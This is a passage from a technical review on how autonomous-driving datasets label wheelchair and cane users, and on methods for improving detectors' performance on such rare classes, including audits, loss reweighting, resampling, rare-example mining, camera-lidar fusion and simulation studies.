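Cityscapes, a German-led collection of street images from 50 cities, classifies people by how they move. Cordts and colleagues define a "person" as someone who would mainly rely on their legs to move, and a "rider" as someone who relies on a device. Riders include cyclists, motorcyclists, skateboarders, people on horses and wheelchair users. A companion pushing a wheelchair is labelled a person, while the wheelchair user is labelled a rider. It is unclear from this definition how to label someone who leans heavily on a walking frame. The wheelchair itself has no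 class of its own and most likely falls under "dynamic", a class for movable things such as chairs, luggage and pushchairs, which Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* lists as void.

The "rider" class still counts towards the score, but networks have been less accurate on it than on "person". One of Cordts and colleagues' networks reached an intersection over union of 77.1 per cent for persons and 51.4 per cent for riders. Wheelchair users belong to this class, in which errors were common, but most riders are cyclists, so the class score doesn't show whether wheelchair users in particular were harder to recognise or how many of the errors involved them.

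*InfraParis* (2023), a dataset from the Paris region, also counts wheelchair users as riders, but it provides detection boxes only for the class "person". Wheelchair users therefore have no boxes, although people sitting on benches do. A detector trained on these boxes would learn to treat wheelchair users as background, unless its developers used the separate pixel labels to exclude these people from training.

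Waymo's public dataset uses four classes for its bounding boxes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. Some of the camera images also have more detailed labels, with 28 classes that include birds, motorcyclists and construction cones but not wheelchairs. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation*, a project that tried to make AI models follow Waymo's rules for annotators, reprints the rules for pedestrians. People on kick scooters, Segways and skateboards count as pedestrians, while people on bicycles count as cyclists, so wheelchair users most likely count as pedestrians. Carried objects, such as umbrellas, are labelled as part of the pedestrian unless they are larger than two metres, so canes and crutches presumably are too.

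Written rules don't guarantee consistent labels, however. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) describes the existing annotations as too noisy, so its tests use 101 images selected by hand because they strictly followed the guidelines. Waymo also says its public data is only a fraction of what it trains its own vehicles on, so the public classes don't show whether its robotaxis recognise wheelchairs.

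Argoverse 2, a widely used dataset from the former driverless-car company Argo AI, has a wheelchair class and includes it in its detection benchmark. COCO, also widely used, has one class for all people and none for wheelchairs.

### An audit of 90,000 people

Few of these datasets record who uses a wheelchair, so counting wheelchair users requires going through the images. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) did this for six datasets in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*. Five annotators examined more than 90,000 people whom the original annotators had already boxed, and recorded each person's apparent age, sex, skin tone and means of transport, and whether the person was in a group. The transport options were pedestrian, wheelchair, bicycle, personal mobility device and unknown, so the labels don't distinguish people with canes,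 crutches or walking frames from other pedestrians.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues give percentages. Multiplying these by the number of people they planned to label in each collection gives a rough idea of the counts:

| Collection | People to label | Wheelchair users | Rough number | Unknown transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (Germany) | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (China, mostly cyclists) | 6,000 | 0% | 0 | 2.0% |
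| CityPersons (mostly Germany) | 6,000 | 0.05% | 3 | 3.9% |
| EuroCity Persons (12 European countries) | 42,000 | 0.09% | 38 | 5.9% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 10,000 | 0.08% | 8 | 5.6% |
| nuImages (Boston and Singapore) | 25,000 | 0.04% | 10 | 2.0% |

That makes about 60 wheelchair users in 90,000 people, or one in 1,500. The WHO estimates that one person in 100 is likely to need a wheelchair, so this share is very low, even allowing for those who don't have one or go out less.

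The count of 60 wheelchair users is uncertain. All five annotators labelled a shared sample of people, and their agreement on means of transport was good, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements involved the label "unknown". Among the people nobody labelled "unknown", 114 got four matching labels and one that differed, or about one odd label in 230. The researchers attributed most of these cases to mistakes, such as swapping a cyclist and the pedestrian next to them. This error rate hardly matters for common classes, but it is several times the share of wheelchair users, and a single annotator labelled most of the 90,000 people. The "unknown" group is also 50 to 80 times as large as the wheelchair group in the four collections that have any wheelchair users. If one in 60 of these unknowns used a wheelchair, the total would roughly double.

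The audit also covers only people whose bounding boxes contain at least 6,000 pixels. In the car camera used for the height and distance calculations, a standing adult is that large only within about 14 metres. Nobody has counted the wheelchair users beyond that distance, where a car still has time to brake gently.

The collections contain so few wheelchair users that adding a label would not, by itself, improve a detector much. A developer who relabelled all six collections would still have only dozens of examples for training and even fewer for testing. Developers can instead collect images of mobility aids on purpose, as two university teams have done for outdoor scenes.

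### One class for disability: Bowling Green

*Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (Sharma, Hade and Tian, 2024) presents a dataset of 2,000 images, mainly from the internet, with 5,932 bounding boxes. Most of the images show people in traffic. The "With Disability" class covers people of any age with a wheelchair, scooter, walking frame, crutches or cane. People without a visible disability are labelled "Children" up to the age of 16, "Elderly" from about 50, and "Non-Vulnerable" in between.

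They trained five detectors that had already learned from COCO. The scores are AP averaged over the usual ten IoU thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Class | Boxes | YOLOX | Average of all five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Disability | 942 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Children without Disability | 1,646 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Elderly without Disability | 815 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Non-Vulnerable | 2,529 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

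The class for people with disabilities had the highest score with every detector, although the "Non-Vulnerable" class had almost three times as many boxes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that mobility aids help because they have regular shapes. This is plausible for wheelchairs, but it can't be confirmed from these scores because wheelchair users and cane users share a class. The detectors may have detected wheelchair users very well and cane users badly.

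The labelling method probably accounts for part of the gap. The first author judged who looked 50 or older, and a detector that assigns a different class makes two errors, a miss in one class and a false alarm in another. EfficientDet and YOLOv5 often labelled elderly people "Non-Vulnerable". Wheelchair use is much less ambiguous than age, so this problem lowers the "With Disability" score less.

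The annotators also skipped background figures that were too small to classify, so the test leaves out the people who are hardest to find. If a detector finds one of them, the detection counts as a false alarm, most likely under the label "Non-Vulnerable", because most passers-by have no mobility aid. These false alarms lower the score for ordinary pedestrians in particular.

The choice of photographs may have made detection easier. An internet search for wheelchair users in traffic mostly returns pictures taken to show the wheelchair, so it is large and in plain view. A car's camera records whatever is in front of it, including wheelchairs that are far away or partly hidden. The test set also has only 196 images, which would contain about 90 people with a visible disability at the collection's average rate.

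The high score shows that a detector can learn to recognise mobility aids from fewer than a thousand labelled examples. Because AP combines finding people with classifying them, it cannot show whether the detector misses wheelchair users less often than other people. All five detectors often missed people of every class against dark backgrounds.

### Nine categories in a Montréal car park

PMMA, the Montréal dataset, has much more detailed labels. They include five wheelchair categories and distinguish people walking with a frame from people resting on one.

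Liu and colleagues filmed in a university car park with a camera on a four-metre pole. These are their seven detectors' AP scores in per cent, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds:

| Category | YOLOX | Best of the seven detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user and companion, as a pair | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Person in a wheelchair that someone else is pushing | 70.8 | 70.8 |
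| Companion pushing an occupied wheelchair | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Person resting with a walking frame | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| Person walking with a walking frame | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 |
| Cane user | 8.8 | 14.0 |

Wheelchair users are again detected better than people on foot, and cane users much worse. Unlike in Freiburg's first system, companions don't interfere with detection here, and the separate labels may be one reason. Detectors commonly run non-maximum suppression separately for each class, so a box labelled "companion" can't delete an overlapping box labelled "person in a wheelchair", though it could if both people were labelled "pedestrian".

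The low score for cane users mostly reflects confusion with other pedestrians, which is substantial in Liu and colleagues' error tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that the cane is too thin to detect reliably. On the larger part of the test, YOLOX with the tracker ByteTrack returned 30,304 "pedestrian" boxes where annotators had labelled 17,383, and 12,147 "cane user" boxes where they had labelled 7,770. This excess suggests that it often gave the same person both labels. A car would have braked for most of these people. Merging the two classes would probably remove most of this apparent failure, but it would also remove the information about who has a cane.

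Another result casts doubt on whether the detectors learned to recognise canes. The test images came from two recordings. One supplied only 799 test images but more than 13,000 training images, and the best tracking scores on it were above 60 per cent for several groups, including cane users. The other supplied no training images, and every combination of detector and tracker scored below 10 per cent on it for cane users. Only two canes appear in the whole dataset, so the detectors may have learned to recognise the student carrying one that afternoon by clothes or by where the student was standing.

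Detection scores for wheelchair users were high on both recordings, so this objection is weaker for them. However, both recordings used the same three wheelchairs on the same day. The participants were graduate students acting out scenes. None of them normally uses a mobility aid, so they may have sat and moved differently from people who use a wheelchair every day.

AP also fell steeply when something hid part of a person. For YOLOX it was 56.0 per cent for people in full view, 13.4 for partly hidden people and 11.1 for the group that Liu and colleagues call fully hidden, which includes people in the shadow of trees. YOLOX still found most of the hidden people, as its average recall hardly changed, at 80.2, 85.3 and 78.1 per cent for the same three groups. Of the seven detectors, only DINO lost a large share of its recall.

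A high recall with a very low AP means many false alarms. The scoring program may have compared all of a detector's boxes with the hidden people alone, so that correct boxes on everyone else counted as false alarms. All three recall figures are also well above the 57.4 per cent that YOLOX achieved on the complete test, so the team must have calculated them differently. Until someone repeats the analysis, the fall in AP is poor evidence that the detectors missed hidden people.

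More detailed labels also give annotators more to disagree about. When Ahmed and colleagues wanted to add Montréal images to their test of manual and powered wheelchairs, they had to leave out 75 images that their annotators had agreed showed powered wheelchairs, because the Montréal team describes its wheelchair class as "self-propelled". That term usually means users push the wheels themselves, but some people would also use it for a chair with a motor.

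### Should a label record disability?

The practical argument for giving people with mobility aids a separate class is that they move differently. Fernández Llorca and colleagues included means of transport in their audit because it affects how people look, move and decide when to cross. A vehicle that recognises a walking frame can allow for a slow crossing, as Ni and colleagues' traffic light does.

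The other argument is that nobody can correct a failure without measuring it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that most methods for making a detector fairer require labels for the groups concerned. In the example at the start of this section, a developer using either void or merged labels could report a recall above 96 per cent without learning that the detector misses two in five wheelchair users.

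However, an annotator who labels disability is often guessing from someone's appearance. A photograph may not support the label "With Disability", since someone on crutches may just have a sprained ankle. A deaf pedestrian, or one with a heart condition, looks "Non-Vulnerable". In the American travel survey, about half of the people with a travel-limiting disability used no device, so a label that depends on visible equipment misses about half of them. This becomes dangerous if a planner treats the absence of a mobility aid as evidence that someone can jump out of the way.

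Fernández Llorca and colleagues had the same problem with other traits. Their annotators could choose "unknown" when they felt they were relying on a stereotype. The annotators disagreed about a person's sex in 14 to 42 per cent of cases, depending on the collection, but about means of transport in only 2 to 12 per cent. Ahmed and colleagues had their annotators record only what they could directly see, and the annotators agreed well on whether a chair was manual or powered (0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Naming the equipment, as in "person using a wheelchair", is therefore more reliable and less presumptuous than naming the disability, because annotators can check it.

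Privacy is harder to solve. Most people in street recordings never agreed to appear in them. Fong and colleagues describe how the nuScenes team blurred faces automatically, then checked the 1,000 nuImages pictures with the largest pedestrians and removed about 50 as too sensitive. Face blurring protects wheelchair users less than most people. If only one person in a neighbourhood has a particular model of powered chair, the chair identifies them, and the recording also shows when and where they were.

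Protecting the people in a dataset can also make it less representative. Ahmed and colleagues excluded 116 candidate images because they showed children, so their data can't be used to test how well a network detects a child's wheelchair. The Montréal team got an ethics committee's approval and the consent of everyone it filmed, but did so by filming students. Recruiting and paying people who use mobility aids would address both problems but would cost more.

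Much of the dispute disappears if the label is an attribute in the test data instead of a class that the detector must predict. Annotators label everyone "pedestrian" and add a note such as "wheelchair" or "cane" where they can see one. The detector only has to find people, and the researcher then calculates the share of each group it found, as Khoshkdahan and colleagues did for pedestrians with hidden legs. The vehicle doesn't have to classify passers-by as disabled or not, and a wheelchair user whom the detector mistakes for someone on foot still counts as found. False alarms can't be split by group, because a box around a signpost contains no person. A robot that has to choose between the stairs and the lift also still needs a class for the wheelchair.

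## Learning from very few examples

A separate wheelchair class helps only if the training data contains enough wheelchair users, and street datasets contain very few. Common objects therefore outweigh rare ones in the error that training minimizes, and a handful of examples can't cover the variety among wheelchair users. Most standard remedies correct the weighting but do little about the lack of variety.

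### Why rare objects lose out

The training program tries to reduce the total error over all labelled objects:

L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N

Here ℓᵢ is the error on object i. The program changes each weight in proportion to the slope of L, which is the sum of the slopes for the individual objects. nuScenes has 208,240 boxes for adults and 503 for wheelchair users, a ratio of about 414 to 1. If every box had a slope of similar size, wheelchair users would contribute about 0.24 per cent of the update from these two classes.

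Suppose a change to one weight lowers the error on each adult by 0.001 and raises it on each wheelchair user by 0.3. There are 414 adults for every wheelchair user, so the adults' total error falls by 414 × 0.001 = 0.414 for each wheelchair user. The combined error falls by 0.414 − 0.3 = 0.114, so the program makes the change even though the detector becomes much worse for wheelchair users.

Even a perfectly trained network favours the common class when an image is unclear. Suppose there are 414 adults on foot for every wheelchair user, and a blurred shape is 20 times as common among wheelchair users as among adults on foot. The probability that the shape is a wheelchair user is only 20 ÷ (20 + 414), or 4.6 per cent, so a network that labels it "adult" is right about 95 times in 100. The errors matter little if the car brakes for both classes, but they lower recall for wheelchair users.

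The 503 boxes may also show as few as 13 people, and a network with millions of weights can memorise that many people, their clothes and the street behind them.

### Rare classes and rare cases

Counting labels reveals class imbalance but misses rare cases within a class. If annotators label wheelchair users "pedestrian", the class looks plentiful even if it contains almost no wheelchairs. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) studies this problem. Its examples are pedestrians in Halloween costumes and vehicles with irregular shapes.

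Most remedies for imbalance need class labels. A program can't give wheelchair users more weight if it doesn't know which pedestrians they are.

A separate class for wheelchair users also has rare cases. Most of its examples may show adults sitting upright and facing the direction of travel, and very few may show children, people in reclining chairs or people who push themselves with their feet. Ahmed and colleagues point out that existing mobility-aid datasets label only the presence of a wheelchair, not its configuration. Their own dataset of 467 images includes such details, but they intend it only for testing.

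### Counting rare objects more heavily

The simplest remedy multiplies each object's error by a class weight w:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N

If the weight is inversely proportional to the size of the class, one wheelchair user counts as much as 414 adults. The network then behaves as if the two classes were equally common. It would label the blurred shape "wheelchair user" with a confidence of 20 ÷ 21, or 95 per cent, and be wrong about 95 times in 100. Labelling mistakes also matter more, because a single pushchair mislabelled as a wheelchair counts as much as 414 adults.

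Yin Cui and colleagues proposed a milder version in 2019. They assumed that each additional example of a class adds less than the one before, and replaced the number of examples n with an "effective number":

effective number = (1 − βⁿ) ÷ (1 − β)

With β = 0.9999, the 503 wheelchair boxes count as 491 and the 208,240 adult boxes as 10,000, so each wheelchair box gets about 20 times the weight of an adult box. However, the formula is based on the number of boxes, and the 503 wheelchair boxes show only 13 people, so they are much less useful than 491 different examples.

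Focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't use class counts. It reduces the error on objects that the network already classifies well:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and γ is usually 2. Suppose the network gives 414 adults a probability of 0.95 each and one wheelchair user 0.2:

| | Ordinary error, −ln(p) | Focal loss |
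|---|---|---|
| One adult | 0.051 | 0.00013 |
| All 414 adults | 21.2 | 0.053 |
| The wheelchair user | 1.61 | 1.03 |
| Wheelchair user's share of the total | 7% | 95% |

Focal loss is only a partial solution because it favours difficult objects, whether or not they are rare. If ten of the 414 adults are standing behind parked cars and also get 0.2, the wheelchair user's share drops to 9 per cent. Ma and colleagues, whose work on rare classes led to hierarchical average precision, trained their lidar detectors with focal loss. One of those detectors, CenterPoint, had an AP of only 0.1 per cent for children.

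### Showing rare objects more often

Another approach, class-balanced resampling, changes the mix of training images by repeating the frames that contain rare objects. It can't balance the classes completely, because the repeated frames also contain common objects. Suppose every wheelchair user in nuScenes appears in a separate frame with five adults, and the program uses each of these frames 50 times. The ratio of adults to wheelchair users then falls from 414 to about 13. More repetition would bring the ratio closer to five, but never below it.

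Peri and colleagues warn that resampling makes rare objects seem more common than they are, which leads to false alarms. Earlier researchers had suggested switching resampling off towards the end of training. Peri and colleagues trained three detectors for 15 passes with their training augmentations and five without. For CenterPoint, mean AP rose from 4.3 to 7.4 per cent on rare classes but fell from 77.1 to 73.8 per cent on common ones. The other two detectors, PointPillars and TransFusion, got worse on both rare and common classes.

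Developers can also paste rare objects into new scenes:

1. They cut out the laser points inside a rare object's box and store them.
2. In another recording, the program finds a free patch of ground.
3. It adds the stored points there, together with the label.

Pasting the same wheelchair user into many scenes means the network can't rely on the street behind them, but the result can be unrealistic. The scene may still contain laser points on a wall that a real wheelchair would have blocked. A wheelchair recorded at 10 metres has far too many points for one at 40 metres. The program may also leave out the companion who was pushing the wheelchair.

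According to Ma and colleagues, resampling and pasting work well for moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but bring no significant improvement for the rarest, such as pushchairs and debris. On Argoverse 2, the street collection whose benchmark includes wheelchairs, the lidar detector VoxelNeXt performed better with pasting switched off. *FSD V2* (2023), which presents a competing detector, also switched it off to make the comparison fair.

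### Borrowing from common classes

A network can learn to recognise a wheelchair user's head, shoulders and arms from examples of other people. How much of this learning it shares between classes depends on its design. The original CenterPoint sorts classes into groups of similar shape, such as pedestrians and traffic cones, and gives each group several separate layers. These layers easily overfit when they have few examples to learn from. Ma and colleagues replaced them with one large shared part and a single small layer per class, which raised AP for pushchairs from 0.1 to 4.3 per cent.

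They also stopped the detector from deleting a box because it overlapped a higher-scoring box of another class. Rare classes tend to get lower confidence scores, so the detector would otherwise often have deleted a correct "child" box and kept an "adult" box.

Their next step was to train on the class hierarchy. The network learns three labels for every object, and the training program adds up the errors:

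error for a child = ℓ(child) + ℓ(pedestrian) + ℓ(object)

Each label has its own score between 0 and 1, so a high score for "pedestrian" doesn't lower the score for "child". This raised CenterPoint's mean AP on rare classes from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent and on common classes from 76.4 to 77.1. AP for pushchairs doubled to 8.7, but for children it stayed at 0.1. With PointPillars, mean AP on rare classes fell from 3.4 to 2.9.

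These scores may understate the benefit for safety. Ma and colleagues ignore the "pedestrian" and "object" outputs after training, because keeping them would produce several boxes for the same person. A car could keep the "pedestrian" output for braking and use the detailed classes only for prediction. A wheelchair user with a score of 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "wheelchair user" would then still count as a person.

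### Searching unlabelled recordings

None of these methods adds new people. Companies with test fleets have huge amounts of unlabelled recordings, which must include some wheelchair users. The audit of six street collections found about one wheelchair user per 1,500 people large enough in the image to label. At that rate, a million people would include roughly 670 wheelchair users, but annotators can't look through a million people to find them.

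Jiang and colleagues developed a way to narrow the search. They tested it on vehicles in Waymo's public dataset, treating those longer than 7 metres as the rare cases:

1. They trained a detector on a tenth of the data, with all its human labels.
2. They ran it on the rest and extracted a list of numbers, called features, for each object it found. Objects that look alike to the network have similar features.
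3. They fitted a normalizing flow, a model that estimates how common any combination of features is.
4. They gave each object a rareness score, r = −log p(x), where p(x) is the flow's probability density for the object's features x. The less common the features, the higher the score.
5. Human annotators labelled the objects with the highest scores, following each one through the whole recording. A separate program labelled everything else.
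6. The researchers trained the detector again on both kinds of label.

Large vehicles made up 2.6 per cent of the objects chosen at random and 30.6 per cent of those chosen using the flow. With automatic labels alone, the detector's AP for large vehicles was 43.6 per cent. This rose to 57.1 per cent when people labelled about 3 per cent of the remaining objects. When they labelled about 6 per cent, the detector matched one trained entirely on human labels.

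The study also separates rare objects from hard ones. An object is hard when the sensor recorded too little of it, for example because a wall hides most of it, and more examples don't help much. When the researchers used the true labels to find the detector's worst errors, they mostly found hard objects. Training on these gave an AP of 34.1 per cent for large vehicles, about the same as training on randomly selected objects (35.5 per cent). Training on objects selected by the flow gave 48.3 per cent.

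The 2022 study did not test the method on pedestrians. If the method made wheelchair users about twelve times more common among the examples it selected, as it did with large vehicles, annotators would still check about 125 people for each wheelchair user they found. People in costumes or carrying odd loads would also score highly. Among vehicles, some of the highest scores went to loading ramps and labelling mistakes.

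The method also ranks only objects the detector has already found, so a wheelchair user whom the detector misses completely never gets a rareness score. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping low-confidence boxes, or by searching the unidentified clusters of laser points that a class-free obstacle detector finds.

### Letting a camera name what the lidar finds

The largest reported gains on rare classes come from combining two detectors. In the 2026 version of their paper, Ma and colleagues retrained a range of detectors on 18 nuScenes classes. CCF, a recent detector that learns from camera and lidar data together, had a mean AP of 79.8 per cent on common classes but only 9.2 per cent on rare classes (fewer than 5,000 examples each).

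Their own method trains a lidar detector and a camera detector separately and joins the results:

1. The program projects the lidar detector's 3D boxes onto the camera image and matches them with the camera detector's boxes by their overlap.
2. It discards camera boxes without a match, and multiplies the confidence of unmatched lidar boxes by 0.4.
3. If the two detectors disagree about the class, it takes the class and confidence from the camera and the position from the lidar.
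4. If they agree, it combines their probabilities: P(class) ∝ P(class, from camera) × P(class, from lidar) ÷ P(class, in general).

For the same detector outputs, the last formula gives rarer classes a higher combined probability. Suppose both detectors give a 40 per cent probability that an object is a wheelchair user. If half of all objects were wheelchair users, each detector would have lowered the probability from 50 to 40 per cent, and the combined probability would be 31 per cent. If only one in ten were, each would have raised it from 10 to 40 per cent, and the combined probability would be 80 per cent. Ma and colleagues choose the general probability that gives the best AP on their validation data, rather than using the real frequencies.

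With CenterPoint and the camera detector Co-DINO, the method scored 80.7 per cent on common classes and 29.2 per cent on rare ones. The camera detector could also train on nuImages, a larger image dataset, because images with 2D boxes are much cheaper to label than 3D scenes. The extra data added 6.6 points on rare classes.

Wheelchairs are not among the 18 classes. The abstract promises an evaluation of all annotated classes, and the list includes personal mobility devices such as kick scooters, which have fewer boxes in nuScenes than wheelchairs do. The classes closest to wheelchair users give some indication of what to expect. The table compares the new method with CMT, another detector that learns from both sensors together:

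| Class | Boxes in nuScenes | AP, CMT | AP, separate detectors joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 87.7% | 89.2% |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 34.4% | 63.9% |
| Child | 2,066 | 4.7% | 32.1% |
| Pushchair | 1,072 | 0.9% | 45.4% |
| Police officer | 727 | 7.3% | 16.1% |
| Personal mobility device | 395 | 4.1% | 42.3% |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Not scored | Not scored |

Below the top two rows, the number of boxes hardly predicts the score. Children have five times as many boxes as personal mobility devices but a lower score. Pushchairs and scooters have distinctive shapes, while a child or a police officer looks much like any other person on foot. This suggests that wheelchair users, who also have a distinctive outline, would score higher than their number of boxes would predict. However, these scores are uncertain because the test portion of nuScenes probably contains only a few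 dozen boxes for the rarest classes.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows that the lidar detector finds most rare objects but misclassifies them. When they replaced the camera detector with perfect boxes and labels, the score on rare classes rose to 73.6 per cent. The method discards camera boxes that have no lidar match, so the lidar detector must have put boxes on about three quarters of the rare objects. On its own, it had scored 4.3 per cent. The gap between these scores is therefore mostly harmless for a car that brakes for any object, whatever its class.

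The results are much worse at a distance. All five detectors compared, including the new one, had an AP of 0.0 for personal mobility devices more than 30 metres away. At that distance, the joined detectors scored 63.9 for adults and 40.5 for pushchairs. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in about two seconds, and the joined detectors take 0.36 seconds to process each frame on a workstation graphics card, although Ma and colleagues had not optimised them for speed.

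### Wheelchairs in Argoverse 2

Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) created *Argoverse 2* partly because researchers had no good way to test how well systems detect pushchairs and wheelchairs. They selected its 1,000 street scenes by hand, looking for crowded places and under-represented objects. Each of the 26 classes in the benchmark, including wheelchairs, has at least 6,000 boxes. Annotators labelled ten frames a second in 15-second scenes, so 6,000 boxes could come from as few as 40 people.

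The first results came from Wilson and colleagues, who trained CenterPoint and found its performance on wheelchairs, pushchairs, dogs and e-scooters "poor despite significant amounts of training data".

Many later papers leave wheelchairs out of their results. *MsSVT++* (2024) excludes them, along with dogs and message-board trailers, because there are too few. *Fully Sparse Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) drops some of the smallest classes from its table but keeps them in the average, so readers can't tell how well the detector did on them. *Voxel Densification for Serialized 3D Object Detection* (2025) is an exception and lists wheelchairs separately. Ma and colleagues report only groups of classes. Wheelchairs almost certainly belong to the rare group, but their own AP could be well above or below its mean:

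| Detector (objects up to 50 metres away) | Common classes | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, original training | 66.7% | 32.9% | 14.1% |
| CenterPoint, retrained by Peri and colleagues | 77.4% | 46.9% | 30.2% |
| CCF | 81.8% | 52.0% | 37.6% |
| Separate detectors joined | 93.9% | 60.7% | 45.3% |

The first two rows use the same detector design and the same recordings. Peri and colleagues attribute the improvement to combining several laser sweeps and to class-balanced sampling. The poor early results were therefore partly due to how Wilson and colleagues trained the detector.

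### Would more data solve the problem?

More examples help. CenterPoint scored 30.2 per cent on the rare classes of Argoverse 2 but only 3.5 per cent on those of nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples per rare class, though the two datasets also differ in their sensors and classes.

But the content of the additional data matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a detector trained with a large amount of automatically labelled data matched one trained on fully human-labelled data for ordinary vehicles. For large vehicles it was far behind, at 43.6 per cent compared with 60.2. The labelling program had learned from the same small set of examples, so it was probably weakest on the same unusual vehicles.

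The number of images can also overstate how varied a dataset is. The Montréal images that Liu and colleagues labelled show only three wheelchairs. Images of a hundred different wheelchair users would probably be more useful for training than ten thousand frames of the same three wheelchairs.

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, describes testing learned models meant to guide automated vehicles through intersections. She presented them with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and in the simulation the vehicles drove into her. The developers explained that the models had not yet been trained on enough people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus later tested versions trained on many more, the models again steered the simulated vehicles into her friend, with greater confidence. She presumes the models had learned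 from the average wheelchair user which direction wheelchairs move.

The story is an anecdote. It doesn't identify the models, give the number of trials or include data that others could check. We also can't use it to estimate how often real vehicles make this mistake.

The mechanism she suggests is plausible, however. Suppose 99 per cent of the wheelchair users in the training data travel in the direction they face. A model can learn this pattern more reliably from ten thousand examples than from ten. If it relies on the pattern, it will predict that a wheelchair user facing away from the road will move away from it, even if that person is backing into it. The additional data makes the prediction worse for this person because it contains more people who move differently.

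The failure she describes is probably in prediction rather than detection. Even if a detector located the friend perfectly and labelled her "wheelchair user", the vehicle could still hit her. A tracker that gives more weight to her measured movement than to the direction she faces would help, and needs no additional wheelchair data. The problem is rarely visible in datasets for training prediction models. Argoverse 2 has a separate prediction dataset with 250,000 scenes, but its moving road users are only vehicles, buses, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

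### Large pretrained detectors

The newest way to reduce the need for labels is to start with a network already trained on a huge number of captioned pictures. An open-vocabulary detector converts each region of an image, and a written phrase, into lists of numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the phrase describes the region. A developer can then search for "person in a wheelchair" without labelling any examples, and the detector reports the regions whose lists are most similar to the phrase's.

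Researchers have mostly tested this on common classes. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) combines the idea with 3D detection, but its tests cover only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in Waymo, plus the ten standard nuScenes classes. One comparison merges pedestrians and cyclists. These results can't show whether the method detects wheelchair users.

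Ma and colleagues trained several camera detectors further on nuScenes and scored them on 2D boxes. On rare classes, Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, reached 29.8 per cent, and Co-DINO, which has a fixed list of classes, reached 34.5. Both had already learned from large public image collections, and both scored far higher than DenseBEV, a camera detector that predicts 3D boxes (3.7 per cent). Pretraining on many ordinary pictures seems to help with rare objects, but learning from language gave no additional advantage here. FOMO-3D, a 2025 system that also uses large pretrained vision models, scored 27.6 per cent on rare classes in 3D, three times CCF's score. All of these detectors still used labelled examples of the rare classes.

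There is little evidence on mobility aids themselves. *SearchAD* (2026) tests how well software can retrieve driving images that contain a given rare object. Its eight scores for walking frames range from 0.1 to 10.9, compared with 22.3 to 60.7 for traffic cones. Even with the best result for walking frames, annotators would have to discard many wrong images, but they could still find examples much faster than by looking through recordings at random.

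Ma and colleagues warn that pretrained models can inherit biases from internet data, which has the same imbalance between common and rare things. Captioned pictures of wheelchairs probably also favour clear views, as Sharma and colleagues' internet pictures do, so a model may still fail to recognise a distant or half-hidden wheelchair. Ma and colleagues know of no large pretrained model that can by itself detect objects in lidar data.

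One proposal is to train models directly on the instructions that experts write for annotators, which usually consist of a definition and a few pictures. For mobility aids, these instructions could describe unusual cases, such as someone who travels backwards. People who use mobility aids could help choose the pictures, and a few pictures would be much easier to collect than thousands of street recordings.

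## Whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often, and how to test it

Scores on rare classes mix two errors, missing a person and giving them the wrong label. To find out whether detectors miss wheelchair users more often than they miss other people, researchers have to compare the two groups directly. Few have done so, and their results contradict each other.

### X-World: wheelchair users score lowest

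The clearest evidence that detectors miss wheelchair users more often comes from *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). The Boston University team found no people with disabilities in the large collections of street images, so it designed 28 wheelchairs and canes and attached them to pedestrian figures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its "cane users" are blind people who sweep or tap a long cane ahead of them, not people who lean on a stick.

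Four cameras on a simulated car and two at pavement level, representing a delivery robot's view, recorded forty hours of traffic in five towns. The researchers kept 72,000 images from these recordings, showing 224,951 pedestrians, including 18,803 wheelchair users and 25,575 cane users. They also collected 383 real images from 80 internet sources, mostly YouTube videos. These show 1,494 pedestrians, including 264 in wheelchairs and 209 with canes.

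They tested Mask R-CNN, a network that marks the exact pixels belonging to each object. It had learned from either COCO or Cityscapes and had one class for all people. To score one group, the program ignored the other groups. The scores are AP in per cent, averaged over the usual ten IoU thresholds:

| Training | Test images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
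| COCO | Simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| COCO, then simulated images | Simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Cityscapes | Simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| Cityscapes, then simulated images | Simulated | 63.0 | 31.5 | 48.0 |
| COCO | Real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes | Real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |

Wheelchair users have the lowest score in every row. The Cityscapes network probably scores 1.2 and 4.5 because Cityscapes annotators label wheelchair users as riders, which trains the network not to classify them as "person".

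A complete lack of training examples can't explain the whole gap. Training on thousands of simulated wheelchair users more than tripled the COCO network's score for them, but the new score was still half the score for other pedestrians.

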